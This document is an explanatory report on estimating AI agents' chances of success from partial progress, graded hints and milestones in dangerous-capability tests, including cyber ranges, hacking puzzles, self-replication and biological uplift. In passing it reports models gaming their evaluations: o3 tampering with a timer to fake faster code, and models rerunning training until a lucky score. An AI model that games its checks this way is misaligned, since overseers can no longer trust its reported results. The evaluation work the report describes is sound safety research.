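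Sometimes the evaluator wants to know how much help an agent needs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first works alone and then gets more help in each round, from simple approvals to advice to shared work, until its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. The result is the lowest level of help at which the agent reaches that threshold. The reasoning is that an agent that earns money after one routine approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval. The method suits threats in which a malicious user is present and willing to help, but it doesn't estimate how often the agent would succeed alone.

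### Bits as a comparison between models

Bits are more useful for comparing two models on the same task than for estimating either one's success rate. When both models fail every run, pass-or-fail scoring shows no difference, but one may need far less help than the other. For this reason, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) prefers evaluations that capture gradual improvement. Because bits are counted at each step, they also show where help was needed, and the evaluator doesn't have to define milestones in advance.

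The minimum of one bit per step matters less in a comparison. Suppose two models each take 12 steps to complete a task, and the expert's help totals 40 bits for the older model and 25 for the newer one. Subtracting the 12-bit minimum leaves 28 and 13 bits, so the difference is 15 bits either way. The newer model clearly needed less help, but for the reasons given above, this difference doesn't mean that its success rate is 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times as high.

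The comparison is unfair if the models divide their work differently. A model that puts five commands into one message is assigned at least 1 bit, while a model that sends them one at a time is assigned at least 5. Subtracting 1 bit per step removes this difference, although a long message also gives the model more chances to make a mistake before the expert can step in. The same expert should judge both models, preferably without knowing which is which, and should repeat some judgements to show how consistent they are. With only three runs per model, a difference of a few bits could easily come from chance or from one strict decision by the expert.

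## Graded hints and the steps that need an insight

A hint can help at a step where the agent never proposes a useful action, because it gives the agent information it did not produce. Expert best-of-N can't help at such a step, because the expert can only choose among the agent's proposals. Teachers use graded hints with students, and AI developers use them in some of the tests they publish with new models.

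### Building a hint ladder

A hint ladder is a series of hints for the same task, each revealing more than the one before. Take the wallet program from earlier, which works only with an unusual setting. A ladder for it could look like this, with invented success rates:

| Level | What the evaluator reveals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no hint | Nothing | 0.1% |
| 1, general direction | The program fails with its default settings | 2% |
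| 2, named method | The network setting has to change | 10% |
| 3, worked substep | The line to edit and its new value | 60% |
| 4, full solution | Every command, from the download to the address | 95% |

The evaluator starts at level 0, moves up whenever the agent fails, and records the first level at which it succeeds. The result depends on how many runs the agent gets. With five runs per level, the evaluator would record level 3 in 53% of tests, level 2 in 37% and level 1 in 10%. With fifty runs per level, it would most often record level 1, although the agent is the same. Reporting the success rate and the number of runs at every level avoids this problem.

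Results also depend on whether each hint goes to a fresh run or to one already under way. An agent that gets its third hint in the same run as the first two has already used part of its budget, and its conversation contains its failed attempts. Starting a fresh run for each hint level takes more compute but makes the levels comparable.

The full solution serves as a control, because an agent that fails even with it lacks something other than an idea, such as the ability to use the tools.

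### Nine steps out of ten

In the chain rule, a crux step is a stage whose success rate is far below all the others. Suppose a task has nine routine steps, each with a 95% success rate, and one step that depends on an idea. The agent gets through all the routine steps 63% of the time. If it has the idea in 1 run out of 10, its end-to-end success rate is 6.3%. If it has the idea in 1 run out of a million, the rate is about 1 in 1.6 million. Either way, the agent can do nine of the ten steps, and a hint that states the idea raises its success rate to 63%. With the hint, only the routine steps remain, so the hinted rate is the same for two agents whose unaided rates differ by a factor of 100,000.

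Partial scores can also hide whether retrying would help. Suppose two agents each make 20 attempts at a ten-step task, and a run ends at the first failed step. Agent A passes each step two times out of three. Agent B can do every step except the third, which needs an idea it lacks. Both agents pass about two steps per run on average. Agent B fails all 20 runs, and agent A has a 70% chance of doing the same, because it has only a 1.7% chance of success per run.

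In 200 more attempts, agent A has a 97% chance of at least one success, and agent B has no chance of one. A hint that solves the third step would raise agent A's success rate from 1.7% to 2.6% and agent B's from zero to 100%.

An evaluator can tell the two agents apart by logging where each run stops. Agent A stops at the first step a third of the time and at the third step only 15% of the time, while agent B always stops at the third. But the 20 failures show only that agent B passes that step less than 14% of the time, at 95% confidence. If agent B had the necessary insight in 1 run out of 1,000, it would have an 18% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts.

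Real agents can get stuck repeatedly in the same place. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Every run of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 converged on the same small change, cutting training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Most of the improvement came from tuning of this kind, and neither model introduced a new idea, though the later model Claude Fable did.

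### Guided and unguided runs on hacking puzzles

In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of runs with and without guidance. They gave eight models 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the solver has to find a weakness in a program and use it to obtain a secret string. In unguided mode, the agent had up to 15 rounds to find the string. In guided mode, it answered a series of questions about the intermediate steps, ending with the string itself, and had up to five rounds and one answer per question.

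The questions worked as hints because a later one could reveal the answer to an earlier one. In one puzzle, the second question asked which file contained a certain flaw, and the third named the file. GPT-4o got the second question wrong but still found the string.

Guidance made little difference. With one attempt per puzzle, the eight models succeeded in 31 of 320 unguided attempts and 35 of 320 guided ones, a gap that could easily be chance. Guided runs also had more rounds whenever a puzzle had more than three questions. Partial credit predicted full success poorly. OpenAI's o1-preview earned the most, with credit for 47% of subtasks on average, but solved only four puzzles in each mode. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 44% and solved seven unguided.

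Guidance mattered more on the harder puzzles. Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how long the fastest human team took. They gave the two best models three attempts at each puzzle with four versions of the agent software, and no unguided run solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. With guidance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one that had taken just over two hours. On the hardest puzzle, which had taken almost 25 hours, guidance pointed to the right type of attack, but no model could carry it out.

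All of these models are long out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model solved a subset of 35 puzzles in all ten trials, without guidance.

### When the agent gets the whole idea

*InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 20 machine learning research tasks based on 14 published papers. Each task asks the agent to invent a method that beats the one in the paper. A simple baseline scores near 0 and the paper's method scores near 80. In one experiment, the hint stated the solution outright. Claude Sonnet 4 received a description of the paper's method right after the task description.

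| Type of task | Score without the idea | Score with the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Loss design (what training minimises) | 13.0 | 22.7 |
| Reward design (what reinforcement learning maximises) | 11.6 | 15.1 |
| Data construction | 25.5 | 15.2 |
| Data filtering | 30.9 | 16.9 |
| Data augmentation | 22.7 | 1.0 |
| Scaffold construction (software around a model) | 36.6 | 21.0 |
| Weighted average | 24.0 | 13.9 |

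The hint helped on the two most exploratory types of task and hurt on the other four. Wu and colleagues explain that the agent with the hint tried to copy the paper's method exactly, and small coding errors ruined the result. Without the hint, it chose a simpler method that it could make work. They expected an experienced researcher who followed the hints to get about 80% of the score, so most of the difficulty remained even on loss design.

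These results come from one model and a few tasks of each type, so the individual differences are uncertain. But they undermine the assumption that each level of a ladder is at least as easy as the one below it. For a cautious figure, an evaluator should use the highest success rate at any level rather than the rate with the most detailed hint.

### Vague hints, examples and facts

An agent may also know what to do but fail to do it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, tested six models in a simulated household where some steps have to come before others. They collected 116 situations in which the agent could take an easy step too early, such as putting a cold mug on the table when the goal was a heated one. Given the full goal, one model, JEV, gave the premature step a probability of 64% and the required step 15%. When the researchers asked it only to heat the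 mug, it gave the required step 78%.

A one-sentence reminder to consider dependencies between the requirements changed success rates by −2.8 to +5.2 percentage points. Liu and colleagues then added a short worked example, in which a mug has to be heated before it goes on the table. Two versions of the same Qwen model improved from 42% to 58% and from 47% to 59%, and GPT Decisions from 21% to 32%. JEV gained five points, GPT Luna hardly changed, and the strongest model, Decider, fell from 90% to 85%.

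An evaluator who tried only the reminder might have concluded that the models lacked the knowledge. The hint level at which an agent first succeeds therefore depends on the hint's form as well as the information in it.

Facts about the task can matter much more than general advice. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RangeFactory*, built 1,148 simulated company networks in which an attacker has to take over three machines in a row. Four models each made one attempt at every network with each of three amounts of information:

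| Model | Entry point and goal only | Plus a network map | Plus the vulnerable services, their known flaws and required passwords | Ratio of last to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% | 3.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% | 5.2 |

The map helped a little, and the details of the flaws helped a lot. The models ranked in the same order at every hint level, which suggests that hinted success rates can be useful for comparing models. But the gap between two models changes with the hint. Kimi K3's success rate was 3.4 times GPT-5.6 Luna's without the extra information and 2.4 times with all of it.

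The flaws in these networks are publicly known. Jiang and colleagues note that naming one may prompt a model to recall something it learned in training, so the last hint level may provide more information than the prompt contains.

### Counting insights

Some evaluators give no hints and count how many of the necessary insights an agent finds on its own. Outside testers gave Claude Mythos Preview a machine learning problem with an unpublished solution that depended on five key insights. Anthropic reports that the model rediscovered four of them, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. Based on a simplified version of the task, the testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to find, implement and test the same four.

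Mythos Preview missed the last insight and did not complete the task. The testers blamed poor judgement about the quality of its ideas, too little testing of hypotheses, overconfident conclusions and a shortage of time. They also said the task may be unusually easy to automate, because it is well defined and gives fairly quick feedback.

Finding four of the five insights in one run doesn't establish a model's chance of finding all five. If the model had an independent 80% chance at each insight, it would find all of them in about a third of its runs. If it always found the same four and the fifth was a crux step, the chance could be close to zero. Testers could distinguish these cases by repeating the run and recording which insights appeared each time.

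A count of insights can at least show what an agent understood, which a performance score may not. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a new training technique. Researchers had recently published one in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen it. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

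GPT-5.6 Sol's method produced 15% of the human method's gain after Epoch adjusted for its slower training, and 35% on a more generous reading. The 15% seems to have come from copying older methods, so it doesn't mean the model was 15% of the way to the new idea. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. The researchers checked the work and found that both models had also inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical training until they got a better score by chance.

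Epoch then tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the paper in training. Astra got the highest score with a partial version of the published method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the paper's result, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper's text. Having the idea was not enough to match the result, so the task had at least two difficult steps.

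### From a hinted success rate to an unaided one

Suppose an agent can reach the goal only by using a certain idea. Its unaided success rate is then

p = a × b × s

where a is the chance that the idea occurs to the agent during a run, b is the chance that it pursues the idea once it has occurred, and s is the chance that it then finishes the task. Runs with a hint give an estimate of s. They contain no information about a or b.

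Two earlier results show how much this matters, because no fixed discount for a hint would have fitted both. In RangeFactory, Kimi K3 succeeded in 55.7% of runs with the full information and 15.4% without it, so by this formula a × b is about 28%. In the hidden-rule worlds that Liu built to study handoffs between agents, a note stating the rules raised success from 0.6% to 95.8%, so a × b is about 0.6%. Success in Liu's worlds was higher than in RangeFactory with the hint, but about 25 times lower without it.

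The estimate of s may be too high or too low. An agent given a hint at the start has its whole budget left to use it, whereas an agent that finds the idea itself may have little time left. A hint also tells the agent that the idea is right, so it may persist where it would otherwise have given up, as Fable 5.1 did. Both effects make the estimate too high. But the runs in which an agent has the idea unprompted may be those in which it understands the problem best, which would make the estimate too low.

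### Estimating how often the agent has the idea

The way to estimate a and b that takes the least compute is to have the agent write many plans without carrying them out. Suppose that 12 of 1,000 plans mention the idea and 3 of those 12 choose it as the main approach. Then a × b is about 0.3%. If the agent completes the task in 60% of runs with the hint, the estimate of p is 0.18%, or 1 in 556. This estimate depends on only three plans, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 1 in 2,700 to 1 in 190, even if the 60% is exact.

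If none of the 1,000 plans used the idea, the upper bound on a × b would be about 0.3%, and that bound would also apply to p, whatever the value of s. A thousand failed full runs would give the same bound on p but use far more resources.

A plan written at the start can't include an idea that comes from something the agent sees later, such as an error message or a surprising measurement. In the spectrum example from the handoff experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol worked out partway through that an axis needed converting. The evaluator can allow for this by saving the agent's state at several points and sampling new plans from each. Small chances add up over a long run. If an agent reconsiders its approach 20 times, with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the right idea each time, its chance over the whole run is about 2%.

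A grader also has to recognise the idea in the plans. If the grader is another model and wrongly accepts 1% of the plans without the idea, a true rate of 1 in 1,000 will look like about 11 in 1,000. A human expert can check the few plans that the grader accepts, but checking the hundreds that it rejects takes far longer.

The agent can also write its own hints. The evaluator asks it for, say, 200 different hints based only on the task description, then gives each to a fresh run. If 2 of those runs succeed, the rate for an agent working from its own suggestions is about 1%. This may be higher than the ordinary unaided rate, because asking for many different hints produces ideas the agent would rarely choose first. That is a reason to run the test for a dangerous task, since a malicious user could do the same. Hints from a stronger model that hasn't seen the solution would show what a user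 with access to both models could achieve. If the model writing the hints has seen the solution, the test measures only s.

Evaluators can also read the transcripts of failed runs and sort them by what happened to the idea. Suppose two agents each fail 100 times, and both succeed once they get the hint. In one agent's transcripts the idea never appears, which puts a below about 3%. The other agent mentions the idea in 30 runs but drops it every time in favour of something else. Both agents have zero successes, but the second needs only slightly better judgement to start succeeding. Mythos Preview is similarly weak at judging its own ideas.

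Transcripts can also show where an idea came from when the agent's summary doesn't. GPT-6 Astra never mentioned the published method in its summary, but Owen and Bye report that it searched its starting code for the method's abbreviation. They took its score mostly as evidence that it remembered the method rather than discovered it. Still, a model may consider an idea without writing it down, so not finding an idea in a transcript is weaker evidence than finding it.

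None of the studies above checked an estimate of a × b × s against a measured unaided success rate. RangeFactory's networks would suit such a test, because agents sometimes succeed there without help. An evaluator could sample plans from Kimi K3 as it explores a network, measure how often it settles on the right services and flaws, and multiply that frequency by its success rate when it is given that information. The product should match the measured unaided rate.

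The evaluator would have to make this calculation separately for each network. Multiplying rates averaged over easy and hard networks would probably give too low an estimate, for the same reason as multiplying stage rates measured from fresh starts. Jiang and colleagues ran each model once per network, so an evaluator would first need repeated runs on a smaller set of networks.

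## Milestones and hints in frontier model evaluations

Since 2024, AI developers and government institutes have published many results in which a model failed a dangerous task but got part of the way. Few of these results include a success rate estimated from the partial progress. The clearest exception, and one of the earliest, is the set of self-proliferation tests that Phuong and colleagues ran on Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 models. Self-proliferation is an agent's ability to obtain money and computing power and keep itself running without human help. The researchers published estimates even for agents that had failed every full run, such as the bound of 1 in 2,700 for "Implement paper". They found no strong dangerous capabilities but saw early warning signs.

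Other evaluators have mostly reported how far a model got or how much help it needed, and then made a judgement.

### Three levels of help on OpenAI's simulated networks

OpenAI gives each new model a risk level in several areas, including cybersecurity, under its Preparedness Framework. At the time of its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), OpenAI had no simulated network to test on. It gave its research agent more than 100 hacking puzzles, ran each one 16 times, and reported how often at least one of 12 attempts would succeed (pass@12). Without web access, the agent solved 82% of high-school puzzles, 55% of college ones and 47% of professional ones. Based on these results, OpenAI gave the agent its first Medium rating in cybersecurity.

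Puzzles of this kind have help built in. OpenAI points out that the contestant knows a weakness exists, follows a linear path and gets a hint about the approach. With web access, the agent also got unintended help, because it often found published solutions to the same puzzles. It succeeded in 29.6% of single attempts at professional puzzles with this access. The rate fell to 17.7% after OpenAI removed the runs in which the agent had found hints or solutions, and web access no longer made a clear difference.

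Two months later, OpenAI (2025) tested the models o3 and o4-mini on two simulated networks. The first imitates a small online shop, and the agent has to get from one ordinary computer to sensitive data in cloud storage. The second has only two machines, and OpenAI made it easier on purpose. Each network had three conditions:

- **Normal:** the agent gets the goal and a login key.
- **With hints:** it also gets a rough plan.
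- **With solver code:** it gets part of the code for a working solution.

OpenAI ran the shop network 30 times per condition and the smaller network 16 times. No model succeeded on either network, either unaided or with hints. With solver code, o3 and o4-mini solved both at a fairly high rate. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a later agent also failed every run without solver code and usually succeeded with it.

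The solver code also worked as a control, like the full solution at the top of a hint ladder. Older models such as GPT-4o struggled on the shop network even with the code, which they did not always read properly, so they lacked basic skills as well as the right idea.

OpenAI also recorded milestones. Without help, the models found the first servers on the shop network but rarely got further. With hints, they got much further but were stopped by one bottleneck, which o3 and o4-mini passed when they had the code. On the smaller network, o4-mini reached every recorded milestone without help but never completed the final step.

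OpenAI left out some necessary milestones because it couldn't detect them automatically, and called the analysis "only a rough measure of progress". ChatGPT agent reached one milestone on the shop network more often than other models, but OpenAI thinks it guessed the answer without passing the previous stage. OpenAI took the milestones from full runs, so multiplying the stage rates would only reproduce the overall success rate of zero.

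OpenAI did not rate any of these models High in cybersecurity. It concluded that o3 and o4-mini did not pose a high risk of *autonomous* operations, citing their results on professional puzzles and their failure to solve either network without solver code. The runs with solver code instead measure what the agent can do for someone who already has part of the solution.

### What the failed runs rule out

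OpenAI calculates its 95% confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the observed attempts. If every attempt failed, every resample contains only failures, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. OpenAI warns that the method gives intervals that are too narrow near 0%.

The exact 95% upper bound on the unaided success rate is 9.5% after 30 failures and 17% after 16. At a rate of 9.5%, pass@12 (the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds) is 70%, so 30 unaided failures can't rule out a pass@12 that high.

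The failures with hints narrow this range. If hints never make an agent worse, its unaided success rate is at most its hinted rate, and the evaluator can pool attempts with and without hints. Sixty failures on the shop network then give an upper bound of 4.9%, and 32 on the smaller one give 8.9%. The assumption is not always safe, since Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on some research tasks when it had the published method. Even with a 4.9% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 30 independent attempts would be 78%.

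OpenAI describes all its results as lower bounds on capability, because better software or longer runs might achieve more. The upper bounds above therefore apply only to the setup it tested.

### Pass-or-fail scoring in the tests of o1

The American and British government institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. They gave the model no graded hints and scored the hacking tasks as pass or fail.

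The American institute gave the model ten attempts at each of the 40 Cybench puzzles. The model solved 18 of them (45%) at least once, while the best other model solved 35%. It succeeded in 34.5% of all attempts, or about 77% of attempts at the 18 puzzles it solved. It failed all ten attempts at each of the other 22, so the 95% upper bound on its success rate for each of these is 26%.

The British institute, now called AISI, used 47 tasks and graded their difficulty by the skill a person would need. The model solved 79% of the tasks at the technical non-expert level. At the next level, cybersecurity apprentice, the published figure is 46% in the summary and 36% in the main text. The model solved none of the tasks in attack planning and execution at apprentice level or above, but the institute drew no strong conclusion because the tests covered this area poorly. The institute also noted that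 a model can fail a task that needs several skills because it lacks only one.

Partial credit appeared only in the software and machine learning tests. The American institute used a scale on which 0% is a simple baseline and 100% is the best human result. On this scale, o1 averaged 48% and the best other model averaged 49%. The British institute had graded scores for two machine learning tasks but converted them to pass or fail at a cut-off of 0.8, so a run that scored 0.79 counted the same as one that scored zero. On these two tasks, o1 succeeded 2% of the time.

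The two institutes also differed in how much they told the model. The British institute gave minimal instructions in its hacking tasks, sometimes less than human contestants had received. The American institute expanded the instructions for its machine learning tasks, so that the agent wouldn't waste time finding out how it would be scored, and dropped four tasks that had little or no starter code. These choices affect how much of the work the agent has to do, though neither institute called them a change in hints.

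The report had no direct role in a risk rating. The institutes warned against treating the results as a sign that o1 was safe or ready for release, and the British institute said it did not have time to assess the limit of the model's abilities.

### Parts of self-replication

AISI's RepliBench (2025) tests the parts of self-replication separately. Its 20 families of tasks cover obtaining resources, copying a model's weights, installing the model on new computers and keeping it running there. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 families, and on the hardest version of 9 families. AISI concluded that current models were not a credible threat but were improving rapidly.

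These figures can't simply be multiplied to get an end-to-end success rate. If attempts are independent, a pass@10 of 50% means a success rate of 6.7% per attempt. An agent facing four such stages has a 1 in 16 chance of passing them all if it gets ten tries at each and keeps its progress, but about a 1 in 50,000 chance if it gets one try at each. Which figure is closer to the true rate depends on how much progress the agent keeps after a failure.

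METR summarizes an agent's results as a time horizon. According to OpenAI, METR had 15 days to test early versions of o3 and o4-mini, and estimated 50% time horizons of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of all attempts. On one task that asked for faster code, it tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by making the timer record an implausibly short time. METR gave successful cheating a score of zero, but a program that checked only the final score would have counted those runs as successes.

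METR did not think the results showed that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks. It added that tests of a finished model can support only limited assurances, and that evaluators may also need to test models during training and check whether the models hide their abilities.

### Anthropic's thresholds for partial success

Anthropic's safeguards depend on a model's AI Safety Level (ASL). For biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, a model reaches ASL-3 if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, and ASL-4 if it substantially helps a moderately resourced state programme. Failing one of the company's *rule-out* tests shows that a model is below a level, while passing a *rule-in* test is evidence that it has reached the level.

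For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic used long virology tasks in which the model had to get every subtask right. A score below 50% ruled out ASL-3 on that test, a score above 80% ruled it in, and a score in between meant more tests were needed. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, using the best of five attempts or a similar measure. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, both between the two thresholds.

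Anthropic also had people write plans for obtaining a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had decided that a ratio up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable. Every plan contained critical failures, so nobody completed the task, but Anthropic considered the ratio of these partial scores too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3, and released Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

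In a later trial, experts with PhDs wrote a detailed laboratory protocol for a difficult virus, and graders counted its critical failures, out of a possible 18. Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning sign. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it lowered this threshold to 1.8 because it thought this better reflected the obstacles people would face in a real laboratory.

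The third column of the table is illustrative and does not come from Anthropic. It gives the chance that a protocol has no critical failures, assuming all 18 are equally likely and independent.

| Group or threshold | Average critical failures | Illustrative chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude Opus 4 (2 days) | 8.4 | 1 in 82,000 |
| With Claude Opus 4.6 (3 days) | 6.6 | 1 in 3,700 |
| With Claude Opus 4.5 (4 days) | 5.6 | 1 in 820 |
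| Old threshold | 4.5 | 1 in 177 |
| New threshold | 1.8 | 15% |

On these assumptions, a flawless protocol is about 27 times as likely at the new line as at the old one. Opus 4.6 was above both lines, so the choice did not affect its verdict. The true chances could be much higher than those in the table if failures cluster in the work of a few weak participants, because the strongest might then make none. They could be lower if some failures are much more common than others. The comparison between models is also unclear, because groups with more days made fewer failures, whichever model they used.

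In another trial for Opus 4.6, Anthropic decided beforehand that the model would reach the threshold only if it produced a significant improvement and at least some participants fully succeeded. People with the model scored about twice as high as the control group, but experts did not broadly judge any single plan likely to succeed, so Anthropic did not count the result as reaching the threshold. One automated biology test requires a design to meet two criteria at once. The models could meet either one, but none reliably met both. Multiplying the two separate success rates would have overestimated how often the models met both.

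Anthropic also gives partial credit on its AI research tasks. On one set of these tasks, it decided that a score below 0.6 could rule out that a model could replace an entry-level researcher. Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612. A score above 0.6 does not establish that a model can do the job, so Anthropic turned to other evidence, including a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work.

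In hacking tests, Anthropic counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of 30 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would meet this standard 96% of the time, and one with a 1% chance would meet it 26% of the time. Opus 4 solved two of four network challenges, the first time a Claude model had solved one without assistance. Opus 4.6 solved all five in its set. Anthropic has no formal capability threshold for hacking.

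Anthropic uses a probabilistic model to estimate end-to-end success rates for weapons work, both with and without its AI models. It leaves these estimates out of its published test results, and it keeps some biological thresholds and results confidential because they are sensitive. Outside readers therefore can't check how a score on a virology task changes the estimate.

### Where in a sequence a model fails

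Knowing which step stopped a model can be more useful than a single score. OpenAI hired Irregular, a security company then called Pattern Labs, to test o3 and o4-mini. In these tests, o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Irregular reports that the models sometimes found information they needed for further access and then ignored it. A grader that only checks whether the information appeared would count that milestone as passed. If the evaluator then started the next stage with a note containing the information, the results would not show this weakness.

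The scoring system in Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* rates each step of a long operation before anyone tests a model on it. The authors of a test score how hard each step would be for a person, from 0 to 10, in five skills such as gathering information and avoiding detection. A sixth skill, planning, gets one score for the whole operation. The formula for combining the skill scores c₁ to c₅ within a step is

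step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^c₅ − 4)

The same formula combines the step scores into a total, except that the number subtracted is one less than the number of steps. The hardest step therefore has the most influence on the total, and two scores of 3.0 combine to 3.7 rather than 6.0. A fifth of the planning score is then added to the total.

This rule fits an agent that keeps its progress between tries. Suppose a score of 3.0 meant a success rate of 1 in e³, or about 1 in 20. Two such steps would take about 40 tries on average if the agent kept its progress, and the natural logarithm of 40 is 3.7. But the chance of passing both steps in one unbroken attempt is 1 in 400, which has a logarithm of 6.0. Irregular does not define its scores as probabilities, so an evaluator can't use the total to work out how often a model would succeed.

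Irregular, for example, scored a ten-step exercise based on publicly documented espionage operations. The hardest step scored 3.4, one of the easiest scored 0.8, and the total was 5.4, in the range for an experienced security researcher. An evaluator who runs a model on the exercise can see which step it stopped at and which skill that step mainly required. This scoring has two weaknesses. It measures difficulty for people, and a model can fail an easy step after passing a hard one. It also leaves out physical access and general programming, even where an operation depends on them.

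### How partial progress enters a risk rating

Of these organisations, only Google DeepMind, in its 2024 tests, published a probability of unaided success calculated from partial progress. The institutes that tested o1 published measured success rates, which are zero for every task the model never solved. OpenAI published milestones and levels of help, AISI published results for components, and Anthropic published partial scores with thresholds.

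The policies behind the ratings mostly leave people to weigh this evidence. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews test results against indicators for each risk level, and looks more closely when a model reaches an indicator or seems close to it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer decide after considering all the evidence. Individual tests can have strict rules, such as the 50% and 80% thresholds for virology, but a rule for one test does not determine the model's overall level.

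The same company can therefore treat partial progress in different ways. OpenAI kept ChatGPT agent below High in cybersecurity, where it had failed every run without solver code. But it treated the agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It reasoned that several recent improvements, each of which looked minor by itself, could together carry a model over the threshold. Opus 4 received stricter safeguards for a similar reason, also in biology, where a single success could be catastrophic and a full test is impossible.

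Evaluators have good reasons to avoid publishing a probability. Sixteen or 30 runs are too few to estimate a small rate directly, and a calculation from milestones has to include every important stage, even those that OpenAI couldn't detect. Models may also become too capable for a test to be useful before anyone has checked the method. OpenAI expected later models to do better on its two networks and had already begun to build harder ones. Anthropic found that, by February 2026, most of its automated biology tests for ASL-4 no longer gave useful information.

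However, without the number, the threshold is also left to judgement. An agent that "needed solver code" might never succeed alone, or might succeed in 1 attempt out of 25, and a company can call either one below High without contradicting its own results. An evaluator who doesn't trust the assumptions behind a milestone estimate can still publish the number of failures at each level of help, the upper bound they imply, and the number of attempts the rating is meant to cover. For the shop network, the company would report 60 failures without solver code and an upper bound of 4.9% per attempt, and would then have to explain why that is low enough.

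## Partial progress and later full success on the UK cyber ranges

During 2026, AI models went from failing every run on AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks, to completing some of the ranges regularly. On one range, AISI also counted the steps each model completed, so the results show how far models got shortly before full success.

That range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so the results don't cover breaking in. Each run is limited to 100 million tokens. No one actively defends the network and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the agent can retry a failed step until its tokens run out.

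### From 16 steps to full success

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the range's 32 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, completed an average of 22 steps and was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of its 10 runs.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), which finished 6 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 2 of 10 runs, its first published result. AISI's later post gives the figure as 3 of 10.

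In July, AISI and the American institute, now called CAISI, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) reports that the model finished the range in one run out of ten. By then, four publicly released models with private weights had also finished it, the best two in 6 and 7 runs out of 10.

The table compares average progress with the number of completed runs. The last column gives the completion rate that each average would imply if all 32 steps were equally hard.

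| Model | Average steps | Runs completed | Implied completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0 of 10 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 25% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |
| Leading American models, July | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 80% |

The models that completed more steps on average also finished at least as many runs, so partial progress ranked the models sensibly, but it was much worse at predicting how often they would finish.

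### If all 32 steps were equally hard

By the equal-stage formula, an agent that passes each step with probability s, and stops at its first failure, completes step k with probability sᵏ. The average number of steps completed is therefore

s + s² + s³ + … + s³²

and the completion rate is s³². An average of 16 steps requires s = 95.33%, which gives a completion rate of about 22%. Opus 4.6 should then have finished about two of its ten runs, but it finished none. At a true rate of 22%, ten straight failures would happen about 9% of the time, so chance alone could explain this.

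The calculation also works in reverse. Under the equal-step assumption, a 30% completion rate requires a per-step success rate of s = 96.3%, which gives an average of about 18 steps per run. Mythos Preview averaged 22. Its three completed runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, compared with about 12 under the equal-step assumption.

Chance could also explain this gap. At the implied rate of 46%, an agent would finish three or fewer runs out of ten about a quarter of the time. But the implied rate is too high in every row of the table, which suggests that the average overstates how often an agent finishes this range.

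### What uneven steps do

One hard step late in the range could produce this pattern. Suppose an agent passes step 21 only 41% of the time and each of the other 31 steps 99% of the time. It completes about 22 steps on average and finishes 30% of its runs, the same as Mythos Preview. If the hard step were step 5 instead, the agent would still finish 30% of its runs but would average only about 14 steps.

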